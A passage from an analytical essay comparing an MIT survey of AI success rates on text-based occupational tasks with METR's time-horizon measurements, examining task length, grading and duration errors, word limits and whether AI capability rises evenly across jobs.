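| B: salmon, free nachos, gift card | $8.76 | $8.76 |
| C: beer, half the calamari | $9.84 | $13.08 |

One slip added $3.24 to each of two bills, so a restaurant using them would have overcharged two groups of guests. The participant noted that the answer contained factual errors. This is the kind of fatal mistake that the compounding argument describes, but it happened in a five-minute task.

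Some bad answers contain no clear mistake. In another scenario, a hotel manager needs a weekend roster that uses no more than 760 hours of labor and gives staff 12 hours of rest between shifts. The good answer listed every shift and its length, for a total of 514 hours. The bad one gave the number of staff on each shift and stated that the roster met the limits, but didn't add up the hours. The shifts come to 402 hours, which is within the budget. The participant complained that the answer was confusing and missed steps. That is a reasonable complaint from someone who has to use the roster, but software that checked only the labor budget would have passed the answer.

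A third example suggests that graders could also be lenient. The scenario asks for a training session on new login software, including a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. In the bad answer, the model wrote little more than headings and put link labels where the guide and quiz should have been. The good answer was much more specific about how to run the session, but it also lacked the guide and quiz and only recommended sending participants links to them. Such an answer could be usable without edits only as a plan for the session, because somebody would still have to write the guide and quiz.

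### Quality checks

Because people paid to answer online surveys sometimes click through without reading, the MIT group included four attention checks and excluded everyone who failed more than one, which removed 11.6% of participants. It also threw out data from people who spent very little time on the pages, contradicted themselves, gave implausible durations, or scored the five answers in highly repetitive ways. In all, it discarded and replaced about 43% of the data it first collected. The published counts exclude the discarded data.

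Discarding so much data is better than keeping careless scores, which would add noise. But the rule against repetitive scores could also exclude a conscientious worker who thought all five answers deserved an 8. Each set of five answers normally had one grader, so the study can't show how often two experienced workers would have agreed.

The order of the answers was also a problem, because people may judge the first answer they read differently from the fifth. The group showed the answers in a fixed order until February 4, 2026, and randomized them after that. Three quarters of the April version's data came from the earlier period. The slope was −0.34 in those data and −0.22 in the randomized data. Chance could explain this difference, and the overall slope hardly changed when Mertens and colleagues corrected the early scores for position. If the fixed order did distort the result, it probably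 made the curve look too steep, which would strengthen the case for a rising tide.

In a small pilot, which supplied 0.6% of the final data, respondents gave the duration before seeing any answers. Excluding the pilot barely changed the slope.

### Work that the study leaves out

The study excludes physical work, so its results cover only part of some jobs. A success rate for installation and repair covers writing and reasoning tasks, such as drafting repair instructions, but not the repairs themselves.

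The study also excluded work with files and software. A model could not open a spreadsheet, look up a customer's record or run a program to see whether it worked. The study could include a bookkeeping problem only if all the necessary figures fitted into a 150-word scenario. Murray points out that the models had all the information they needed, whereas in a real workplace it may be incomplete or hard to gather.

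A model also couldn't ask a question, get a reply and try again. For the O*NET task of helping students with their coursework outside class, the scenario describes a student with dyslexia who has a literary essay due the next day, and the model has to outline how it would run a 30-minute video call. The worker graded the outline, so the test didn't measure whether the student would have understood the explanation or written a better essay. This is uncomfortably close to the home health aide's written procedure, which the group used in its own prompt as an example of a scenario that covers very little of the task.

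The sample of occupations is also uneven, because some workers are easier to find on a survey website than others. Mertens and colleagues think the occupations that are hard to reach may also be hard to automate. If so, the measured success rates are too high for text-based work as a whole.

### The April and July versions

Mertens and colleagues published their first results in April 2026, while still collecting data, and their revision is dated July 21. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?* describes the April version, and some of the April figures still circulate alongside the new ones.

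| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Evaluations | over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Slope, all models | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Success rates across job families | 47% to 73% | 50% to 69% |
| Frontier models in spring 2024 | 50% success on three-hour tasks | 60% success on 1.5-hour tasks |

The July data cover 57.6% of the tasks that passed the filters. They include 12,078 scenarios, usually two for each task.

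The large difference between the figures in the last row is misleading because they describe tasks of different lengths, and shorter tasks are easier. The curves for all models together allow a fairer comparison, and they barely changed between April and July, even though the July version uses more than three times as much data. Both versions predict a success rate of 60% for a 2.75-hour task, the median length in the July data. For a 25-hour task, the April curve predicts 53% and the July curve 54%.

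The order of the answers may partly explain the slightly flatter slope. Data from the randomized period had the flatter slope from the start, and if the group kept randomizing after April, that period accounts for nearly four fifths of the July data, up from one quarter.

The range across job families is narrower, as one would expect with larger samples. April's highest success rate, 73% for installation, maintenance and repair, came from only 120 evaluations, or about 24 scenarios. In July the same family still had the highest rate, at 69%.

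## The case for rising tides: what the 41 models showed

The MIT data can be used to test the compounding argument. Together, the 41 models gave usable answers on about 67% of 15-minute tasks. If their failure rate per minute were constant, they would succeed on 0.67¹⁰, or about 2%, of 2.5-hour tasks and on practically no 25-hour tasks. The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the workers' ratings gives success rates of 61% at 2.5 hours and 54% at 25 hours.

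### The effect of task length

On this pooled curve, which has a slope of −0.27, making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points from the average of 60%. To match MIT's success rates, κ in the Weibull formula would have to be about 0.09, compared with 1 for a constant failure rate and roughly 0.7 for METR's agents. Steadily accumulating mistakes could produce such a flat curve only if tasks of the same length differed enormously in how error-prone they are.

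Murray reports that AI can already do a minimally sufficient job on 50% to 75% of text-based tasks. That range roughly matches the two ends of the curve, which are 73% for a one-minute task and 51% for a task of two working weeks. Both percentages are averages over all 41 models, and the best models did better.

A logistic curve is always smooth, so fitting one to the data could hide a sudden drop in success rates. In the April version of their paper, Mertens and colleagues checked for this by sorting the tasks into ten groups by duration and fitting a straight line to the groups' average success rates. The line fell by about seven percentage points for each tenfold increase in duration and accounted for 98% of the variation among the ten averages. A sudden drop would have left some averages far from the line. The check is most convincing for tasks of one to ten hours, which make up most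 of the sample.

Long tasks might also fail more often for reasons unrelated to their length. Engineers, for example, may have longer and more technical tasks than waiters. When Mertens and colleagues adjusted for participants' demographics, occupation and differences between models, in various combinations, the slope was between −0.17 and −0.25. At those slopes, making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate by only four to six percentage points. In the April data, occupation was the adjustment that mattered. Comparing tasks only within the same occupation changed the slope from −0.31 to −0.22, so part of the apparent effect of length was due to the kind of work.

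Even the unadjusted slope barely helps predict whether a single answer will be usable. In April, accounting for duration improved the statistical fit by less than 1% over predicting the same success rate for every answer. Adding the model's size and whether it came out in 2025 or earlier raised the improvement to only 1.7%. Whether an answer is usable therefore depends mostly on other factors, perhaps the details of the scenario or how strict the grader was.

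### Raising the standard

A lenient standard could produce a flat curve, because graders who passed anything that looked professional would pass long and short tasks about equally often. A stricter standard might show that answers to the longer tasks were weaker. The table below shows the three curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted, one for each quality standard.

| Task duration | Usable without edits (7 or more) | At least average worker quality (8 or more) | Better than an average worker (9) |
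|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 57% | 32% |
| 150 minutes | 61% | 50% | 27% |
| 1,500 minutes | 54% | 44% | 23% |
| All tasks | 60% | 49.7% | 27% |
| Slope | −0.27 | −0.26 | −0.21 |

Requiring a higher score lowers the whole curve without making it steeper, and the curve is somewhat flatter at the top score. This is evidence against the idea that AI's long answers are merely passable while its short ones are excellent. It doesn't rule out lenient grading, though, because the same people assigned all three scores. Someone who can't see the flaw in a nine-month training plan may give the plan a 9 as readily as a 7.

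Because the curves are so flat, the time horizon depends heavily on the choice of bar. Raising the bar from 7 to 8 lowers success by only ten percentage points but cuts the 50% horizon from about 100 hours to about 2.6. At a bar of 9, the curve is below 50% for every task in the study.

### Differences between kinds of work

If AI automated one field after another, at any given time it should do very well in some fields and very badly in others. Among the 22 job families in O*NET, success rates range from 49.8% for Legal to 69.0% for Installation, Maintenance and Repair, so AI is neither useless nor reliable in any of them. However, averaging over two years of models hides some of the contrast that a single model might show, and a broad family can contain occupations with very different success rates.

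The 19-point gap between installation and law is still large compared with the effect of length. On the pooled curve, a task would have to become about a thousand times longer for success to fall by as much. In April, construction, transport and production ranked near the top, while management, science and engineering ranked near the bottom. This order is less surprising given that written tasks are a small and perhaps undemanding part of a mechanic's job, whereas writing and analysis are most of what a lawyer does.

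The slopes vary too. About half of the families have a statistically significant negative slope, between −0.14 and −0.39. Making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate by 3.5 percentage points in the flattest of these families and 9.7 in the steepest. In the rest, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero.

A slope that isn't statistically significant can mean either that the curve is flat or that the family has too few ratings to tell. In April, for example, law had 250 ratings and a slope of −0.04 with a standard error of 0.32, so the data were compatible with any slope from −0.67 to 0.59. The July data include 600 legal ratings, which should reduce the standard error to about 0.2. The margin of error would still be about 0.4 in either direction, which is larger than the difference between a flat curve and the steepest significant slope.

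Small samples probably also explain the steepest slope in the April version, −0.93 for personal care and service, which includes work such as hairdressing and childcare. That is almost as steep as the −1.08 that Mertens and colleagues report for METR's tasks, and they singled out personal care and service as the notable exception to the rising tide. But the estimate was based on 485 ratings. With more data, the July revision has no significant slope steeper than −0.39. April's next two steepest estimates, −0.45 for architecture and engineering and −0.41 for arts, design and media, were also steeper than that.

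When researchers estimate 22 slopes from small samples, the most extreme one is usually extreme partly by luck. If every family had the same slope of about −0.23, chi-squared, a standard measure of scatter, would average 21 for the 22 April estimates. Its actual value was 22.5, so the April data gave no good reason to think that the families' slopes differed.

Mertens and colleagues write in July that the slopes differ sharply across job families and that a slope from one field can't be applied to another. More data may well have revealed real differences, but the curves are still fairly flat, since the steepest significant slope is little more than a third of METR's. Computer and mathematical occupations, the family closest to METR's software tasks, had an unremarkable slope of −0.25 in April.

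### Newer models against older ones

The most direct evidence for a rising tide comes from comparing models of different ages, because the wave and the tide are claims about what happens when AI improves. A flat curve shows only how AI performs on short and long tasks at one time. A pooled curve could look flat even if all recent progress had been on half-hour tasks.

Mertens and colleagues split the 41 models into 16 from 2023 and 2024 and 25 from 2025. The curve for the newer models is higher and almost parallel to the curve for the older ones (slopes of −0.27 and −0.28), so the newer models are better by about the same amount at every task length. The pattern is the same when the work must match average worker quality. When the work must be superior, the slopes differ slightly, but the difference is not statistically significant.

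This movement is a tide because the curves are flat as well as parallel, so the gain in percentage points is nearly the same at every task length. Being parallel is not enough, since METR's steep curves also keep roughly the same shape as they move. The table below uses the equations from the April version to show the gains at three lengths. It also shows the advantage of larger models over smaller ones.

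| Task duration | Newer models' advantage over older | Larger models' advantage over smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 points | 10 points |
| 150 minutes | 8 points | 9 points |
| 1,500 minutes | 8 points | 7 points |

Newer models improved by almost the same amount on tasks that take a person 15 minutes and tasks that take 25 hours, contrary to the compounding argument.

It is harder to establish whether the improvement reached every kind of work. Mertens and colleagues also compare newer and older models within each job family, but the small families have little data. If the 600 legal ratings are spread evenly over the 41 models, about 370 are for newer models and 230 for older ones. The margin of error on the gain is then at least eight points, which is as large as the gain across all families. Models could have made no progress in a small family, or improved twice as fast as the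 average, without the data showing it clearly.

The range of success rates across fields shows only that AI does better in some fields than in others. Murray takes it as a sign that AI is advancing at different speeds in different occupations, but AI's success rate in legal work could stay 19 points below its rate in installation for years while both rise at the same pace.

The comparison also can't show that the improvement was gradual. If every model had improved by eight points on January 1, 2025, the two groups would have produced the same pair of parallel curves.

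### Larger models against smaller ones

Size has a different effect from age. Mertens and colleagues compare 20 models with more than 100 billion parameters with 21 smaller ones, and find slopes of −0.32 for the larger group and −0.23 for the smaller. The larger models are better overall, but their advantage narrows as tasks get longer. The paper describes their improvement on longer tasks as modest, but in the April equations they were still seven points ahead on 25-hour tasks, compared with ten points on 15-minute tasks.

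Fourteen of the 20 larger models came out in 2025, compared with 11 of the 21 smaller ones, so some of the apparent effect of size could be an effect of age. Mertens and colleagues therefore estimated both effects together. The differences remained statistically significant and about as large as before.

The researchers suggest that improving AI on long tasks takes more than improving it on short ones. On this view, adding parameters helps a model more with short tasks than with long ones. Newer models improved equally on both, so they must have benefited from something besides size. The comparison does not identify what that was, and developers changed many things between 2023 and 2025, including the training data and how much models reason before answering.

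The tilt is hard to explain with the chain-of-steps account, in which a better model raises the curve without changing its slope of −γ/σ. Because γ is a property of the tasks, and both groups of models answered tasks from the same pool, the larger models would need a σ about 30% smaller. Their σ could be smaller if they are less likely to fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as not knowing the subject. Length would then account for more of the remaining failures, making the curve steeper.

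If that is right, AI could become more wave-like as it fills the remaining gaps in its knowledge. The newer models show no sign of this, even though a larger share of them are big. But their other improvements may have helped most on long tasks, offsetting the effect of their size.

The size groups are rough. Some developers don't publish the size of their models, so Mertens and colleagues sorted these by apparent class, counting o4-mini as large and GPT-5 mini as small. They also went by total parameters, although some models use only a fraction of these at a time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model in the larger group, uses about 5 billion. Such errors would tend to shrink the measured difference between the groups, so the true effect of size may be greater than the measured one.

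### Checking for steep curves behind the average

METR fits a separate curve for each agent, while MIT's main curve combines 41 models, which could hide steep individual curves. Suppose every model almost always succeeds on tasks up to some length and almost always fails on longer ones, but the limit differs between models. As tasks got longer, they would exceed the limits of more and more models, so the average success rate would decline gently even though each model's own curve was steep.

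This could flatten MIT's curve a little, but it can't plausibly explain the whole result. If each model had a slope of −2, as METR's agents do, a pooled slope of −0.27 would require a typical model's horizon to be about a million times longer or shorter than the median model's. In METR's data, the horizon of o3, from 2025, is only about 3,300 times that of GPT-2, from 2019.

Mertens and colleagues fitted curves to individual models and found that they were not systematically steeper than the pooled curve. In April, they also adjusted the pooled estimate for each model's general ability. If differences between models had been flattening the pooled curve, this adjustment would have made it steeper, but the slope hardly changed.

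The researchers also fitted a separate curve to the frontier models for each quarter from spring 2024 to summer 2025. The slope could vary between quarters, so a sudden improvement on one range of task lengths would have been visible. The results were consistent with a curve that rose steadily and kept the same slope.

However, the quarterly groups overlap, which makes any change look smoother. Each quarter has between three and ten frontier models, and seven of the ten in the last quarter were also in the previous one. Those seven would dilute a big improvement in the three new entries (GPT-5, its "thinking" version and GPT-5 mini). The April version repeated the analysis with a stricter list on which no model appears twice, and the results were qualitatively the same. Those estimates are less precise, though, because a quarter can have as few as one model.

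The last test looks for a gradual change in the slope. Mertens and colleagues let the effect of duration vary with a frontier model's release date. They estimate that the slope becomes 0.027 flatter each year (standard error 0.031). In April, the estimate was −0.032 (standard error 0.052), which would mean the slope was getting steeper. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

The July figure is precise enough to rule out a rapid change in the slope during the period studied. Even at the steep end of the 95% confidence interval, the slope would change by only about −0.03 a year, and the frontier curve would take more than 20 years to go from −0.31 to METR's −1.08. But the newest model in the sample is from August 2025, and new ways of training or using AI since then could have changed the slope much faster.

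For the average text-based task, length is one of the weaker influences on success. Making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, slightly less than the newer models' advantage over the older ones in the April data, which was about 0.3. Moving from legal work to installation and repair raises the log-odds by 0.8, and asking for better-than-average work instead of usable work lowers them by 1.4. A manager who wants to know whether AI can take over some of the office's writing would therefore learn more by asking what kind of work it is and how good it has to be than by asking how many hours it takes.

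## Why MIT and METR measured such different slopes

Mertens and colleagues fitted their own equation to METR's data and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the −0.27 in their survey. Both results could be right if AI fails differently at office work than at software. But the two groups also used different measures of duration and success, and very different tasks, and each of these choices could change the slope.

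### Comparing single models

METR states its slopes per doubling of task length, and MIT states them per tenfold increase. On its software and research tasks, METR reports a slope of about 0.6 per doubling for the average model. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so this slope is −2.0 in MIT's units. MIT's slope of −0.27 is equivalent to 0.08 per doubling. Doubling a task's length therefore raises a model's odds of failing by 82% in METR's data and by about 8% in MIT's.

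The difference between −2.0 and −1.08 suggests that Mertens and colleagues fitted one curve to all of METR's models together, although they don't say so. Pooling the models flattens the curve because they differ so widely in ability. Their horizons typically lie roughly a factor of ten above or below the middle one. With that much spread, pooling models with individual slopes of −2 gives a slope of about −1.3, which accounts for most of the difference.

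MIT's models are much closer in age, and their individual curves are not systematically steeper than the pooled one, so pooling flattened METR's slope far more than MIT's. The fair comparison is between slopes for single models, which are −2 for METR and about −0.3 for MIT, a nearly sevenfold difference.

If most models on a benchmark have slopes below 0.25 per doubling, METR also considers the link between task length and success too weak for a meaningful time horizon. MIT's slope is a third of that threshold, so METR would not calculate time horizons from MIT's data.

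The gap could be closing. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that newer models' slopes have been approaching the flatter slope of METR's human testers. It also calls this trend noisy, and says the trend became statistically significant across companies only with Claude Opus 4.5. METR's own analyses give little support for it. METR's predictions for held-out groups of tasks were more accurate with a single slope shared by all models than with a separate slope for each.

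### Very short tasks

METR's suite, unlike MIT's, includes tasks that take a person a few seconds. Near-certain success on such tasks could make METR's curve steeper. But when Mertens and colleagues refit METR's data without the shortest tasks, the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99, so those tasks explain only about a tenth of the gap between METR's slope and MIT's slope of −0.27.

For recent models, very short tasks can even have the opposite effect, because an occasional failure on an easy task can flatten the fitted logistic curve. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Those figures imply that the slope steepened from about −1.4 to about −2.2.

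### Errors in task duration

Workers can misjudge how long a task takes, and these errors flatten the curve of success rate against task length. If a worker records a one-hour task as taking five hours, its result raises the average success rate for five-hour tasks. With enough such errors, the "short" and "long" groups contain similar tasks and have similar success rates.

Mertens and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether misreported durations could explain their result. They assumed a true slope of −1.08, added random errors to the durations behind their 60,845 evaluations, and refitted the curve 1,000 times for each size of error. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, meaning that half of the durations were at least 5.5 times too long or too short. They call errors this large implausible and conclude that misreporting is unlikely to explain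 their result.

However, the simulation overstates how large the errors need to be. Workers' reported durations already contain errors, but the simulation treats all of their variation as real and adds further errors. In a simple model, the slope shrinks in proportion to the share of the variance in log duration that is real, so a fourfold reduction requires three quarters of the variance to be error. To reach that share, the simulation had to add errors with three times the variance of the reported durations. In the actual survey, errors only need to make up three quarters of the reported variance, which is a quarter as much. The typical error is then half as large on the logarithmic scale, so the median error falls from a factor of 5.5 to the square root of 5.5, or about 2.3. A direct calculation from the published spread of durations gives 2.4.

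An error of that size is quite possible. METR compared its researchers' estimates of task length with how long people later took to do the tasks, and judged that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. That corresponds to a median error of about a factor of two. MIT's errors may be larger, because each worker made a single guess, while METR's researchers sometimes consulted an expert. But MIT threw out implausible durations, which should have removed some of the worst mistakes.

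Kwa and colleagues at METR also found evidence that estimates can exaggerate the difference between short and long tasks. They hired people to do six tasks from a coding benchmark whose annotators had sorted tasks by expected duration. The four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, and the two estimated at one to four hours each took between two and three hours. Six tasks is a very small sample, and the annotators had imagined an engineer who already knew the code, but the actual times varied much less than the estimates.

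If MIT's median error was a factor of 2.4, four fifths of its tasks really took between about one and seven hours, rather than between half an hour and 25 hours. Comparing tasks within occupations, which gave MIT an even flatter slope of −0.17, would make the problem worse because it removes some of the real differences in length but leaves the errors.

Nearly all the workers estimated duration after reading five answers. Polished answers could have made the job look easier and bad ones harder, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Mertens and colleagues report a slope of −0.26 for estimates made before reading the answers. But their table lists the full 60,845 observations for that slope, while according to the text, only a small pilot asked for estimates first.

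This problem affects METR's curves less because its tasks range from one second to 30 hours. A twofold error hardly matters when durations differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

### Errors in grading

Random mistakes about whether an answer is usable also flatten a curve. Suppose graders give the wrong verdict on a fraction e of answers, good and bad alike. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is

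e + (1 − 2e) · p

If a fraction e of verdicts is wrong in each direction, the slope around a success rate of 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e. If these were the only errors, e would have to be about 37% to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27, or about 32% at MIT's average success rate of 60%. Graders who guessed at random would get 50% wrong, and two graders with an error rate of 37% would agree only slightly more often than two who guessed.

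MIT's data allow a partial check on whether careless grading flattened the curve. If it did, the most attentive participants should have produced a steeper curve, but Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.27 both for people who passed all four attention checks and for people who failed one.

Even an attentive grader may lack the expertise to score accurately. Kwa and colleagues report that when METR had people score AI solutions to real problems from one of its own code repositories by hand, scores from different maintainers of the code correlated at 88–91%, but scores from outside contractors correlated at only 50–60%. If the scores were yes-or-no verdicts, those correlations would correspond to error rates of 2–3% for maintainers and 11–15% for contractors. MIT's workers know their occupation but not the fictional restaurant or factory in the scenario, so they are probably more like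 the contractors.

An error rate of 13% flattens a curve by only about a quarter, but this effect multiplies with the flattening caused by wrong durations. The table gives a rough estimate of the true slope that would produce MIT's measured −0.27, assuming the two kinds of error are independent.

| Median error in duration | True slope with perfect grading | True slope with 13% of verdicts wrong |
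|---|---|---|
| None | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| 1.5 times | −0.32 | −0.43 |
| 2 times | −0.49 | −0.67 |
| 2.3 times | −0.78 | −1.06 |
| 2.5 times | −1.30 | −1.76 |

If MIT's workers made errors like those METR measured (a factor of 2 in duration and 13% in grading), the true slope would be about −0.7. This would explain about half of the fourfold gap, but only about a quarter of the distance to −2. The result is very sensitive to the duration error, and increasing that error from a factor of 2 to 2.3 is enough to reach METR's pooled slope. Nobody has measured how large the MIT workers' errors were.

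Leniency among graders is harder to rule out than random error. A waiter can check three restaurant bills by adding them up, but the flaws in a training programme may not show for months. If graders wrongly pass a larger share of bad answers on long tasks, they flatten the curve, even if they all agree.

### The job and its written plan

MIT's example of a one-week task is to design a leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees that loses 18% of its frontline supervisors a year. The chief operating officer wants a nine-month programme to develop new ones, with a budget of $150,000. Participants work three shifts at two sites in a unionized environment, and can spend no more than 10% of their time away from the job. The answer has to cover about ten things, including selection criteria, mentoring, job rotations, a curriculum and a way of measuring results. A 700-word answer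 has room for about 70 words on each.

A training specialist who spends a 40-hour week on this 700-word document presumably uses most of that time to find out which managers can spare people and what the union will accept, price the coaching, and revise the design when one of the answers rules it out. These steps depend on each other, so an early mistake can ruin later work. The model skips them and can, for example, write that executives will act as mentors without finding one who agrees.

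In MIT's shorter tasks, the model's written answer is closer to the whole job. A waiter who has written three correct bills has finished the job. For the half-hour task of helping a student, the model only outlines the session. For the four-hour status presentation, it can write the text of the slides, but it can't investigate why two departments report different completion figures. In these examples, the test covers less of the job as the job gets longer, which would flatten the curve even if AI were bad at long jobs.

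The chain-of-steps formula, in which γ measures how quickly the number of critical steps grows with task length, gives an idea of how much this could matter. The good answer to the restaurant task is about 110 words. The longest permitted answer has about six times as many words, although the leadership programme is supposed to take 480 times as long to complete as the restaurant task. If critical steps grow in proportion to the text, γ is about 0.3. A model whose slope would be −2 on tasks with γ = 1 would then have a slope of −0.6 on MIT's tasks.

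Raising the word limit would not fully solve this, because GPT-5 wrote the scenarios to need answers of at most three pages. Mertens and colleagues do not test whether the limit affects the slope.

In MIT's defense, employers sometimes do want a plan. The chief operating officer asked for a design, and the workers confirmed that their scenarios were realistic and representative. For such work, the flat curve shows that AI can write a usable plan for a large project nearly as often as for a small one. It gives little evidence of whether AI can carry out the project. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), the group's own announcement of the study, mentions that AI still fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. That is hard to reconcile with a 60% success rate unless completing a project is much harder than answering a written question about it.

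METR tries to measure the connected work that MIT's format leaves out. METR (2026) stressed in a January clarification that a time horizon counts serial human labor. By that standard, much of the week's work in MIT's leadership example was never given to the model.

### Why METR's long tasks are so hard

Mertens and colleagues think the difference in the kinds of tasks may matter more than the presence of very short ones. They describe METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, as relatively deterministic, while their own tasks often have many acceptable answers and draw on a wider mix of skills.

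But subject matter alone can't explain the difference, because even computing tasks give a flat curve in MIT's format. Their April slope was −0.25, with a standard error of 0.09, which rules out anything close to −1.08.

Before MIT published, METR had also found that length had only a weak effect on some benchmarks. METR reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes, a slope of roughly −0.5. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more basic steps, because the questions stay about the same length. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect, it ran GPT-4o mini on a benchmark that marks the segments needed for each answer. Success fell by only about three percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant footage, and the result was compatible with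 no effect. MIT's cap on answers may similarly keep the test about the same size even when the job grows.

METR's longer software tasks, by contrast, are harder in several ways at once. For example, they tended to be messier. Kwa and colleagues checked tasks for 16 signs of messiness and found that each additional sign lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points beyond the effect of length. A curve based on length alone therefore attributes some of the effect of messiness to length. The size of the effect is uncertain because METR chose to look for properties that it expected to trouble AI.

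Even METR's messiest tasks are fairly tidy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and none exceeded 8, whereas METR thinks writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. MIT's self-contained scenarios remove most of this messiness from long jobs as well as short ones.

People struggled with METR's longer tasks too, and on many of them fewer than half of the paid testers' attempts succeeded. By METR's method, the testers had a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, though METR considers this too low because its payments encouraged people to give up early. MIT collected no human answers, so we can't tell whether its week-long tasks are harder for people than its short ones or just take longer.

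Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR for using unrealistic software tasks and a small, biased sample of human testers. METR has partly made the first criticism itself. Kwa and colleagues say that the automatic scoring used in its main suite tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for value judgments. A program that passes every test can still be unacceptable to its maintainers.

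The hand-scored repository problems avoided this, because maintainers judged whether they would accept the code into the project. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.88, 0.85 and zero out of 1 on three problems that had each taken a maintainer five minutes. The one it failed only required simple comments in ten files. It also scored zero on two 20-minute problems and one that took almost four hours. Six problems are too few to estimate a slope, but they show that a model can fail a very short task when people judge whether the result is usable. Human judgment could therefore flatten a curve by lowering success on short tasks.

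In the same experiment, the AI's results fitted the outside contractors' much slower times better than the maintainers' times, which raises doubts about whose time to measure. MIT got its time estimates from experienced workers, who may resemble the maintainers. Even if their estimates were accurate, they could be poor predictors of how difficult a task is for AI, which would flatten the curve.

An outside reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, suggests a smaller gap. It finds that four different models fit METR's data about equally well, and that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long. If so, the 50% horizon would be 40 to 60 times as long as the 80% horizon, and the slope would be about −0.8. But when METR tried other reasonable fits for recent AI models, the curves became steeper, with 50% horizons up to 35% shorter and 80% horizons up to 100% longer. The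 reanalysis is therefore unlikely to close most of the gap, unless METR's checks all missed the same problem.

### What survives

Very short tasks explain almost none of the gap between MIT's and METR's slopes, and pooling makes the published gap too small. Errors in duration and grading probably explain some of the gap, and the format of MIT's tasks could explain more than either kind of error.

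Together, the word limit and measurement errors could explain the whole difference. The word limit could reduce a slope of −2 to −0.6. Errors of a factor of two in duration and 13% in grading would then reduce it to about −0.24, slightly flatter than the slope MIT measured. These inputs are plausible guesses, so the calculation doesn't prove that AI fails in the same way at both kinds of work. Office work may consist of loosely connected pieces, with success depending mostly on what a model knows. MIT could test this by timing workers on a sample of its long tasks and giving AI agents the same files, software and colleagues to consult.

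The difference in speed is harder to explain away. The table compares how long one task would take to go from 10% to 90% success, using the formula 4.39 / δ, where δ is the yearly gain in log-odds.

| Data | Yearly gain in log-odds | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, frontier models | 0.41 | 10.7 |
| MIT, corrected for 13% wrong verdicts | 0.55 | 7.9 |
| METR, horizon doubling every 207 days (2019–2025) | 1.06 | 4.1 |
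| METR, horizon doubling every 131 days (since 2023) | 1.68 | 2.6 |

METR's rows match MIT FutureTech's description of METR's models as going from almost never to almost always succeeding "in just a few years". Errors in the durations barely affect MIT's yearly gain, because it comes from comparing models by release date. In the chain-of-steps account, the word limit doesn't affect it either, because δ doesn't depend on γ. So even if MIT's flat curve is largely a product of its method, models still seem to have improved more slowly at writing usable answers for office jobs than at completing METR's software tasks. Grading errors would have to be much larger than 13% to explain that difference.

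## Whether a smooth average can hide sudden jumps

MIT's flat curve shows that AI's abilities don't drop sharply at a certain task length, but they could still drop sharply for some other reason. Success at a task may depend on one hidden difficulty, such as adding up a bill, knowing a state's labor law or getting the tone of an apology right. Such difficulties can occur in both five-minute and week-long tasks. If AI masters them one after another, its performance on each task jumps abruptly, but the averages can still look smooth.

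### Ten tasks

The table compares two hypothetical worlds with the same ten tasks, five that take 15 minutes and five that take 25 hours. In the first, each task poses a different difficulty, and AI always fails the task until it masters that difficulty and always succeeds afterward. It masters one task a year, starting with a short one and then alternating between long and short. In the second, AI is equally good at all ten tasks, and its success rate on each rises by ten percentage points a year.

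| Year | Short tasks AI can do | Long tasks AI can do | Average success rate | Success rate on every task if all rise together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 60% |
| 7 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 8 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 80% |

The two worlds have identical averages, and in years 4, 6 and 8 the success-duration curve is completely flat in both. But where tasks flip from failure to success one at a time, nobody sees a half-reliable AI. Someone whose task flips in year 7 has an AI that is useless for it in year 6 and perfect a year later.

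A smooth average does limit how many tasks can jump at once. If three of the ten tasks required arithmetic, a model that learned arithmetic would raise the average by 30 points. In the MIT study, each model has about 1,500 ratings, so the difference between two models' success rates has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If AI went from complete failure to complete success on 200 of the 6,648 tasks, the average would rise by three points, which could easily be mistaken for sampling error. The same jump on 2,000 tasks would raise the average by about 30 points, far more than the margin of error.

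Mertens and colleagues expect a crashing wave to be narrow, so a long series of small, unconnected waves would fit their definition and still produce the smooth averages they report.

### What the ratings reveal about single tasks

Task length and release date explain almost none of the variation between single answers. For frontier models, an equation using both has a pseudo R² of 0.017, where 0 means it fits the outcomes no better than a constant success rate and 1 means it predicts them perfectly.

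That leaves plenty of room for hidden differences in task difficulty, but it isn't evidence for them, because the unexplained variation could also be chance. In the ten-task example, the year alone gives a pseudo R² of about 0.06 whether tasks flip one at a time or all rise together. Adding the task's identity to the equation makes prediction perfect in the first case and doesn't improve it in the second.

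The MIT data can't support that comparison, because the researchers didn't test any task on all the models. Five models answered each scenario, and there were usually two scenarios per task, so a task typically has only ten ratings, split between two problems. If the researchers drew the models at random, any pair, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, answered the same scenario only about 150 times. When all five answers to a scenario fail, the task may be beyond AI, or the only grader may be strict.

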